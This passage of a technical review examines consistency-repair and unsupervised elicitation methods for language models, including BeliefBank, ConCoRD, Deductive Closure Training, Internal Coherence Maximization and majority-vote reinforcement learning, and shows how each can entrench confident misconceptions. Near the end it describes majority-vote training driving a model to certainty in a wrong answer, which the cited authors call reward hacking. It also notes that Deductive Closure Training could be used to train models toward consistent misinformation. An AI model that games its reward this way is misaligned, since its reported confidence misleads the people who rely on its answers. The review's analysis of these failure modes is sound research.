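When a solver resolves the contradictions, the model's confidence determines q, the share resolved toward the truth. For pairs in which exactly one statement is true, q is the share in which the model gave the true statement the higher confidence. The repair therefore helps only if the model tends to be more confident in true statements than in false ones.

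For a well-calibrated model, confidence is a good guide to which statement to keep. If we treat the two ratings in the brain example as independent probabilities, the first statement alone is true with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the second alone with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and neither with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The statements cannot both be true, so we divide each probability by the total, 0.37, to get 73%, 19% and 8%. The solver's choice would be right in almost three out of four such cases, and the brain example would be an exception. But a model trained on many repetitions of a myth may be confident in it because it is popular. If many of the contradictions in a dataset involve such myths, q can fall below one half.

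With more statements, the solver keeps the side with the greater total weight. Suppose the model also gives 0.7 to "injury to almost any part of the brain has some effect" and to "brain scans show activity in every region". The three true statements now weigh 2.54 together, more than the myth's 2.20, so the solver rejects the myth. But if the model also gives 0.8 to "most brain tissue has no function", the false side weighs 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.59, and the solver again keeps the myth. The two false statements probably come from the same misconception, but the solver counts them as separate evidence.

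The choice of cost function also affects which belief gives way. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses the confidence itself, multiplied by a constant, instead of the log-odds. With log-odds, it takes three true statements at 0.7 to outweigh a myth at 0.9, but with confidence it takes only two, because 1.4 is more than 0.9.

If a belief A implies a consequence B, the constraint "if A then B" holds whenever B is true, so accepting B gives A no support, but rejecting B counts against A. A few mistaken "no" answers can therefore overturn a correct belief even when the model accepts most of its consequences. Mitchell and colleagues corrected for this by giving the best score to cases where the belief and its consequence are both true, and found that the correction consistently helped.

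### Consistency gains and accuracy gains

Two other systems, unlike BeliefBank and ConCoRD, change the model's weights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on its own repaired answers. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) puts the rules into the training loss instead of using a solver to repair answers.

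Most of the test statements about animals and plants are false, so a model could get about 90% of them right by always answering no. Three of the studies therefore report F1, which combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Each row below gives the model's scores before and after training or repair, in percent.

| System | Supplied from outside | Consistency | Accuracy |
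|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, solver only | 2,612 rules, plus 1,072 labelled facts for setting weights | 72.5 → 96.0 | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD on Macaw-Large | a pretrained model for relations, plus labelled facts for tuning | 83.5 → 92.0 | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
| Deductive Closure Training, own seeds | a few labelled examples in prompts | incompatible claims both accepted: 34.4 → 19.2 | 63.2 → 73.0 |
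| Logically consistent fine-tuning of Macaw-Large | labelled facts about seven entities and 2,224 general rules | 83 → 99 | F1 81 → 96 |

The rows use different tests and settings, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. Even the raw F1 score for Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, differs by 14 points between the first two studies.

BeliefBank's solver worked on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The raw model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Many of its errors were strange and isolated, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". The model also accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Rejecting the first would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and other accepted statements, so the solver rejected the second. Common knowledge about animals and plants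 is well connected, whereas few other beliefs support a random error. A popular myth comes with related false beliefs, so this success is weak evidence that the solver would correct myths.

Part of the gain in F1 also comes from how the test was labelled. Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, then labelled the rest using the same rules that the solver enforced.

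Accuracy can also rise while consistency stays about the same. Kassner and colleagues put three randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant into the prompt before each new question. F1 rose from 69.3 to 77.8, while consistency barely changed, from 72.5 to 72.3. Compared with random selection, choosing the three earlier answers most likely to clash with the new one raised consistency by 8.7 points, to 81.0, but F1 by only 1.7 points, to 79.5. Putting earlier answers in the prompt could also spread a mistake. For example, after the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, including that answer in the prompt led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

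Marking every statement false is a trivial solution here as well, because every implication then holds and no exclusion fails. Kassner and colleagues added reverse rules to discourage this, for example that anything with a tail must be a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. Strictly, an all-false set satisfies those rules too, because nothing in it has a tail. They only prevent the solver from accepting that something has a tail while rejecting every animal it could be. The penalty for changing the model's answers keeps the solver from rejecting everything.

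A 2025 successor by Lin and colleagues reaches a similar result without using confidence. It treats each comparison, such as which of two US states lies further east, as an arrow between two points. One method looks for an order of the points and reverses the arrows that contradict it. A second method gives each point a position and moves the points until they fit as many comparisons as possible. Both recover the true order when errors are sparse. The repaired maps of the United States from GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, are both perfectly consistent, but GPT-4o's resembles the real map while Qwen2-7B's is close to random. Many models also made systematic errors when comparing negative longitudes. If a model reverses such comparisons every time, its answers are consistent with each other, so neither method corrects them.

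### Training on the repaired answers

Deductive Closure Training (DCT) starts from seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or the model itself. The model writes further statements that each seed implies or contradicts, and rates the probability that each is true. The method then picks the most probable set of truth values consistent with those relations and fine-tunes the model on the result. For fact-checking, the training data also include statements marked false. In the brain example, this would teach the model to answer "false" to "every region of the brain is used", without conveying the 27% probability that the choice was wrong.

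Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of claims about well-known people, places and things. Prompting alone gave 71.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the model's own seeds, without implications or contradictions, gave 80.0%, and the full method gave 83.5%. Leaving out the search for a consistent set reduced the full method's accuracy to 77.5%. The logical constraints may therefore help, but the averages come from three runs with spreads of about three to five points, and fine-tuning on the seeds alone produced most of the gain over prompting.

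A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The published figures include how often the model accepted both claims and how often it judged both correctly. The third column shows how often it rejected both, which follows from those two figures and the accuracy.

| Training | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both right | Accuracy |
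|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Adding contradictions to the seeds cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 20.4% to 12.0%. This is a large improvement on the usual measure of incoherence, but accuracy didn't rise. The model rejected both claims correspondingly more often, which an exclusion rule permits because it only forbids accepting both. Nearly all of the apparent gain in coherence therefore came from the model answering "false" more often.

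Akyürek and colleagues also prove that DCT improves the answer to a given question if two conditions hold. First, the seed answers must be correct with probability at least p*. Second, seeing a correct seed answer must multiply the chance of answering the question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. If p* is 0.8 and the model is right half the time, a correct seed must raise its chance to at least 0.625. Correct seeds alone then contribute 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, which matches the old accuracy, and any correct answers that follow from wrong seeds add to that. Both conditions depend on whether answers are true, and a coherent set of misconceptions would fail the first. The proof also covers a simplified method without the consistency check, so it can't show that making answers consistent improves them.

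Training on consequences also works when the seed statement is false. To test how well models absorb new information, Akyürek and colleagues taught a model counterfactual statements, fixed their truth values to "true", and asked questions that depended on them. With ten such statements, ordinary fine-tuning produced the answer that followed from the false statement 0.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the best version of DCT. With 1,000 statements, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. This is useful when a fact has changed, but it would spread a misconception in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the technique to train models toward consistent misinformation.

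### Putting the rules into the loss

In the framework of Pres and colleagues, DCT resembles one round of posterior regularisation, which finds a consistent set of answers close to the model's own and then moves the model toward it. A soft constraint instead adds a penalty for inconsistency directly to the training loss. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari's method is closer to this second kind. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, given the model's probabilities for the individual statements:

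L = −ln P(rule holds)

For two statements that exclude each other, the rule fails only if both are true, so P = 1 − p₁p₂. In the brain example, this gives L = −ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = −ln 0.37 = 0.99.

Training can reduce the loss by lowering either probability, but it doesn't lower both equally fast. If the two log-odds could move independently, their gradients would be proportional to 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. These factors are 0.1 for the myth and 0.3 for the true statement, so the log-odds of the true statement would fall three times as fast. A smooth loss therefore favors the more confident belief, as the solver does.

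Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, warn that this loss on its own can make a model less factual. Their example is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Three of the four possible pairs of answers satisfy this rule, including two in which the daffodil isn't a flower. They therefore add known facts to the rules. Adding the fact that a daffodil is a flower leaves only the pair in which it is also mortal.

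The later study shows the effect of different rules on Llama-2-7B. The last two columns measure whether the model contradicts itself, without reference to the right answers.

| Training | F1 on facts | Consistency under negation | Consistency under implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
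| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The negation rule doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so the second row is the nearest of these tests to consistency training without labels. Consistency under negation rose, while F1 fell slightly and consistency under implication fell a lot. (The running text of the study reports a 19% gain in factuality for this model, which contradicts its own table of results.)

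The model in the third row scored almost perfectly on facts and implications, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. If the test had included the negated statements, the model would have got only about half of all the answers right, one per pair. Training on both kinds of rule removed most of these contradictions but lowered F1 on the original facts.

The benefit of the rules also shrinks as more labels become available, so they are most useful for extending a small number of trusted facts to many others. On Macaw-Large, Calanzone and colleagues compared their loss with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled facts. With 5% of the training facts, the rules raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.81 and consistency from 0.82 to 0.92. With 10%, consistency was still higher (0.93 against 0.90), but F1 was lower (0.89 against 0.91). With 75%, ordinary fine-tuning was equally consistent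 and slightly more accurate.

### False rules

So far the rules have been correct, and the harm came from a false belief that outweighed a true one. A false rule can also do harm, even when every belief is correct. Calanzone and colleagues use the rule that birds can fly as one illustration. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.1 to "a penguin can fly". Both judgments are right, but they break the rule. The penalty is 2.94 for rejecting the first statement and 2.20 for accepting the second, so a solver that enforces the rule marks "a penguin can fly" as true.

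We can include this in the condition for a useful repair. Let r be the share of detected contradictions that are real, and suppose that each repair changes one answer. In a real contradiction, the changed answer was wrong with probability q. If the rule is false and both answers were right, any change creates an error. Repairs then raise accuracy only if

r × q > 1/2

If r and q are both 0.7, their product is 0.49, so the repairs do slightly more harm than good even though the rules and the model's confidence are usually right.

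In a real case from BeliefBank, the raw model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this answer. The model had also accepted that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules connected such traits to cats. Together, these weak rules outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline.

ConCoRD replaces hand-collected rules with relations estimated by a model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For Macaw-Large, the estimated relations gave an F1 of 0.914, compared with 0.862 for the hand-collected rules, though those rules gave slightly higher consistency (0.934 against 0.920). For the larger Macaw-3B, the estimated relations scored higher on both measures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following a fixed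 list. But estimated relations also cause errors. With implications alone, Macaw-Large's F1 was 0.827, just below the 0.831 it had without any repair, and replacing the inference model lowered Macaw-3B's F1 from 0.931 to 0.892.

The clearest evidence of damage comes from DCT. In one experiment, the researchers generated statements related to the unlabelled test claims and trained on those, reaching 84.5% accuracy. When they added implications and contradictions proposed by the model, accuracy fell to 80.3%. They then had the same model double-check each proposed relation and discarded those it didn't confirm. This removed half of the 28,711 statements, and accuracy rose to 85.5%. In the smaller experiment with the model's own seeds, double-checking made almost no difference (83.7% against 83.5%). Because one model both proposes and checks the relations, a relation it misjudges every time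 will pass.

External checks can be stricter. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) studies reasoning puzzles in which a small model translates the text into formal rules and a solver finds the answer. With a Qwen model, 99.1% of fully traceable translations were correct, and none of the others were. With a Gemma model, the figures were 100% and 11.8%. A puzzle states its own rules, so translations can be checked against its text. Rules about birds or brains have to be checked against evidence about the world, and Calanzone and colleagues state that their method assumes its rules are correct.

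## Searching for labels that predict one another

Repairing contradictions requires a list of rules, and some of the rules may be false. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* proposes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses only very simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. ICM relies mostly on mutual predictability, which is how well a model can predict each label in a set from all the others. Labels that follow a single rule are easy to predict from one another if the model has already learned the rule. ICM searches for such labels, and the hope is that the rule they follow is truth.

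### The score and its degenerate optima

ICM starts with a list of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It looks for the True and False labels with the highest score:

U = α × P − I

P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ and all the other claims with their labels)

P is the mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, ICM puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples and records the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ. I is the number of contradictions, with each contradictory pair counted twice, once in each order. The weight α starts at 50.

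The table gives scores for five ways of labelling four claims: Canberra is the capital of Australia, Sydney is the capital of Australia, Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and Toronto is the capital of Canada. Each row lists the labels in that order. The probabilities are made up but plausible.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | Pairs with both True | Pairs with equal labels |
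|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | 2 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | 2 |
| True, False, True, False (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| False, True, False, True (best-known city) | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| False, True, True, False (mixed) | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | 0 |

The two constant labellings have the highest mutual predictability because a model can continue them by copying. After three True labels, it can predict a fourth without using any facts about capitals. To predict the correct labels, it has to infer the rule and use facts about capitals, which makes its predictions less certain.

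The consistency term is meant to rule out the constant labellings, but whether it does depends on the consistency rule. For maths problems and TruthfulQA, the stated rule is that two different answers can't both be true. "All False" satisfies this rule, so it would keep the best score in the table. Other tasks compare two responses, pairing the claim that A is better with the claim that B is better. If paired claims must get opposite labels, both constant labellings break the rule. In tests without the consistency term, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, a set of such comparisons, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

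Even when a labelling breaks the rule, the penalty can be too small to bring its score below that of the correct labels. In the example, with α at 50, "all True" scores 50 × (−0.21) − 4 = −14.3, while the correct labels score −21.1. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly during the search.

Requiring opposite labels leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Mutual predictability then scores the mixed ones much lower because they follow no single rule. This improves on the negation rule, which gives every consistent labelling the same score, but it doesn't rule out the misconception that a country's best-known city is its capital. The correct labels score higher here only because I assumed 0.90 for them and 0.80 for the misconception. For countries whose capitals the model has barely learned, the misconception could score higher.

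### The search

No computer could try every labelling of 2,000 claims, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label. New claims with a logical link to labelled ones get up to 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, with the other labelled claims in the prompt.
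4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly declines.

The last step, borrowed from simulated annealing, lets the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the published settings, the search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 with a probability of 61% at first and about 2% after 1,000 steps. The final labels then serve as fine-tuning data for the same model or as examples in its prompt.

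The search gives nearly random results if it starts with no labels, and it often gets stuck if everything is labelled at the start. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA only moderately, because later steps can correct those labels.

Calculating U takes one model run per labelled claim, and all the claims have to fit into one prompt. A scalable variant replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. The model labels the whole dataset, and in each group of linked claims its most confident label overrides the others. The procedure then splits the data into folds, keeping linked claims together. For each fold, it trains a model on all the other folds and uses that model to relabel the fold, again resolving contradictions in favour of the most confident label. It merges the new labels, retrains and repeats. This takes one training run per fold instead of one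 per label, but it has the same weakness as the solvers, because a misconception the model is confident about can override a true claim it is less sure of.

### Results against gold and human labels

The main tests used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, with about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of the first three tasks below. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on each kind of label. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten samples.

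| Task | Model | Outside labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 8B | 78.1 (gold) | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 70B | 92.0 (gold) | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 70B | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 70B | 80.5 (gold) | 79.7 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on the fourth. Without training or examples, the Llama models had scored close to chance on those three. On the blog posts, five human annotators never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time.

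ICM's labels also worked better as examples in the prompt than gold labels with random errors added to match ICM's accuracy. The suggested explanation is that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably follow the model's misunderstandings, and training on them would make those misunderstandings harder to remove.

In a larger test, the researchers used 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model scores an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two hard test sets, most reward models were close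 to chance, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels apparently added something that the search couldn't find in the pretrained model.

### How much of the gain comes from mutual predictability

The TruthfulQA result isn't fully unsupervised, because the consistency rule in that experiment used the gold labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the model recognises that one of them is wrong, the rule marks the others false too. Removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately, so the use of gold labels probably doesn't explain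 most of the result, but the 90.9% accuracy overstates what the method can do without them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried much simpler methods. In one, the model labels some claims unaided, then labels others with a sample of those labels in its prompt. After each round, the method resolves contradictions by keeping the most confident answer. This method closed 83–100% of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many gold examples in the prompt. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of it. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what the task looks like, which gives it no information about which claims are true.

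Researchers disagree about which part of ICM matters most. Its developers credit mutual predictability, while Shrivastava and colleagues credit consistency and the reuse of earlier predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who had also been replicating the work, agreed that consistency seemed to be a much larger factor. The two views partly overlap, because labelling new claims in light of earlier labels tends to raise mutual predictability even when no one optimises it directly.

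The match with gold labels also depends on dataset size. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around ten percentage points. Their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. They didn't test ICM at this size. A small set of gold labels may mainly bring out what a model can already do, whereas a large set can teach it something new.

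They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the official code and settings that the developers confirmed, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached 65% and then fell to 60%. Without gold labels, a developer wouldn't know when to stop the search. However, one of ICM's developers had independently replicated the original findings with different code and a different model, so the method may be fragile rather than ineffective.

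### When the model has a different concept in mind

ICM's developers designed one task to make it fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. On this task, ICM with Llama 70B did no better than random guessing.

The failure may be due to the search rather than the score. If every label already followed the sun rule, the model could probably detect the pattern and predict each label from the rest. But the search starts from eight random labels, and nothing leads it from there to the sun rule, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM finds salient concepts, meaning ones that come readily to the model for the given prompt. A popular misconception may be more salient than the correct answer, so ICM may find the misconception instead.

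### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model, so coherent answers are those the model can compress well.

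ICM's mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, while coherence conditions it only on earlier ones. Coherence can therefore penalize a consistent falsehood that mutual predictability does not. Suppose a model always accepts or rejects a conspiracy theory's two claims together and gives the theory a probability of 1%. Mutual predictability is 0, the highest possible, whether the model accepts both claims or rejects both, because each answer is certain given the other. Coherence is log₂ 0.01 = −6.6 for accepting both and log₂ 0.99 = −0.01 for rejecting both. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar concern, that beliefs which support each other may be circular.

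Coherence doesn't rule out constant labellings. If every label is True, the first few take some bits to write down, but each one after that takes almost none.

The theory's guarantee treats coherence as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages a model from memorising its training labels. Given N gold labels, one chooses the answers that maximise

accuracy on the N labels − √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

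Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Otherwise, accuracy over all the questions is at least

1 − √[(−4χ* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where χ* is the coherence of the true answers. Suppose the model needs 100 bits to encode the truth and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 gold labels, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80%. With 1,000 it is 36%, and with fewer than 412 the formula guarantees nothing.

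The guarantee is stronger when the true answers are more coherent, so the choice of model matters. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model, which they call the prior, is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice. The proof assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in the answers. For 100-bit answers, the bound concerns outcomes much rarer than one in 10³⁰. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that they haven't compared coherence with other regularisers in experiments.

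This is also why they call the whole pipeline semi-supervised, meaning it combines labelled and unlabelled data. The search for coherent answers uses no labels, but the pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of human text, which serves as the labelled examples. They conjecture that maximising coherence under such a model has about the same effect as the formula with gold labels, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They give a heuristic argument for this but don't claim a proof.

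On this account, the method works if pretraining has made the truth coherent enough. In response to the objection that the search might settle on a conspiracy theory, Qiu and colleagues say that pretraining data makes most such theories less coherent. They require the true answers to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model, and say that otherwise the search may end in a coherent falsehood. That condition seems too weak for a search without labels. If the truth has a coherence of −100, the average set −120 and a popular misconception −90, the truth meets the condition but the search still ranks the misconception higher.

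Their experiments show both gains and over-optimisation. The researchers repeatedly had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct re-answer 100 maths problems with its other answers in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires gold labels. On separate test problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt.

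In another experiment, they applied 2,048 rounds of this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model produced phrases such as "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they picked a set-up where this effect was especially clear. The shared style made the answers easier to predict from one another but no more informative about photosynthesis.

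### Three tests under harder conditions

Most of the successes above come from datasets where truth is salient, the labels are roughly balanced and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. In place of ICM, they repeatedly prompted the model with its own predictions, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained to compare pairs of numbers, an easy task with known answers. Their baselines were random probes and prompts with random labels, and their upper limits were probes and prompts that used gold labels.

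**Salient features other than truth.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect maths solution. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how salient the distraction is, and real data often contains expert opinions. Cluster normalisation had helped against random words but did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

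**Imbalanced training sets.** The algebra of normalisation implies that CCS should fail when every training example has the same label. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but when trained only on incorrect ones they surprisingly did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Results were poorer on a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of ten computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them without labels had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. Performance was already low with balanced data, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this partly to salient features such as length.

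**Impossible tasks.** Some questions have no agreed answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply ICM to moral judgement partly for this reason, since competing moral frameworks make gold labels hard to construct. Canavan and colleagues scored each method on their mixture of maths solutions and political claims by its relative confidence, which should be high:

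½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores, with the two sets weighted equally)

This measure equals 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without gold labels stayed below 0.6, including some that ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Some methods had learned to tell maths from politics. Repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels are easy to predict from one another, so neither the consistency rules nor mutual predictability would flag them.

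Canavan and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 predictors, using either random probes or the leading PCA directions. One version gave each predictor a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the group so far on most examples. Another gave more weight to predictors that did better on the easy task. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the LIAR statements when the prompt asked for correctness. But on online comments, they still detected toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. A majority vote can't help if most of the predictors follow the same wrong feature.

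The second remedy was to add labels from the easy task, either by training a probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels or by using those labels to weight an ensemble. This didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. Training on the easy labels alone did best on the computer commands, because it didn't use the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, less than the 0.75 that CCS scored on balanced data.

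## Majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning

A majority-vote reward measures agreement among repeated answers to one question, rather than among answers to different statements as in the methods so far. The model answers and votes again after every update, so the targets change during training. On maths problems, this reward has sometimes raised accuracy about as much as training on the right answers. In one longer run, it produced a model that worked out science problems correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

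### One training step

1. **Sample.** Take a batch of questions and draw a group of responses to each one, typically 16.
2. **Vote.** Read the final answer off each response. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half the votes.
3. **Reward.** Give a response 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. **Compare.** Turn each reward into an advantage, which measures how far it lies above or below the average for its group.
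5. **Update.** Change the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, write the vote and the reward as follows, where yᵢ is the final answer of response i and G is the size of the group:

ŷ = the answer y that maximises Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

rᵢ = 1[yᵢ = ŷ]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Training on gold labels follows the same five steps, except that the target comes from an answer key. The two rewards therefore differ only on questions where the majority is wrong.

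### From votes to advantages

The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), standardises the rewards within each group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Let a be the share of responses that support the majority answer. A share a of the rewards equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the mean is a. The variance is a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a², which simplifies to a(1 − a). Substituting gives

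supporters: (1 − a) / √(a(1 − a)) = +√((1 − a)/a)

dissenters: (0 − a) / √(a(1 − a)) = −√(a/(1 − a))

| Majority share a | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +1.11 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.90 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

As the majority grows, each supporter gains less and each dissenter loses more. If 15 of 16 responses agree, each supporter gets +0.26 and the lone dissenter gets −3.87. Because the formula depends only on a, training makes the dissenting response less likely even if it is the only correct one.

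When all the responses agree, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in this case. A unanimous group then has no effect on the update, whether its answer is true or false. A model that consistently gives the same false answer therefore gets full reward, and training on that reward does not correct it.

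### A wrong answer at 45% against a right one at 35%

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers 20% of the time. To see what repeated updates do, we assume that the group is large enough for the vote shares to match the model's probabilities, and that each update multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to 0.2 times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%.

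| Updates | Most common wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 23% | 13% |
| 4 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The right answer declines at the same rate as the occasional errors, because none of them match the majority answer. With a gold label as the reward, the same rule would have raised the right answer from 35% to 74% in four updates.

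Groups used in practice are small enough that the right answer can win by chance even when the model is more likely to give the wrong one. The right answer would get more votes than the wrong one roughly 28% of the time in a group of 16, and roughly 17% of the time in a group of 64. Drawing more samples makes the vote a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is right.

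Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition about model collapse. Let y* be the model's most probable answer to a given question before training. Gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward makes the probability of y* converge to 1. If y* is wrong, the model ends up certain of a falsehood, which they call reward hacking.

Their training objective also includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model. A fixed penalty weight keeps the probability of y* below 1, because the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of y* by e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, this would still raise that probability from 45% to 99.99%.

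If training on one question does not affect the answers to others, the proposition implies that a single response could become as accurate as the original model's majority vote, but no more accurate, because training would make the most likely answer to each question the only answer. The share of questions on which the most likely answer is right corresponds to q, the share of contradictions resolved toward the truth.

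### Gains on maths problems

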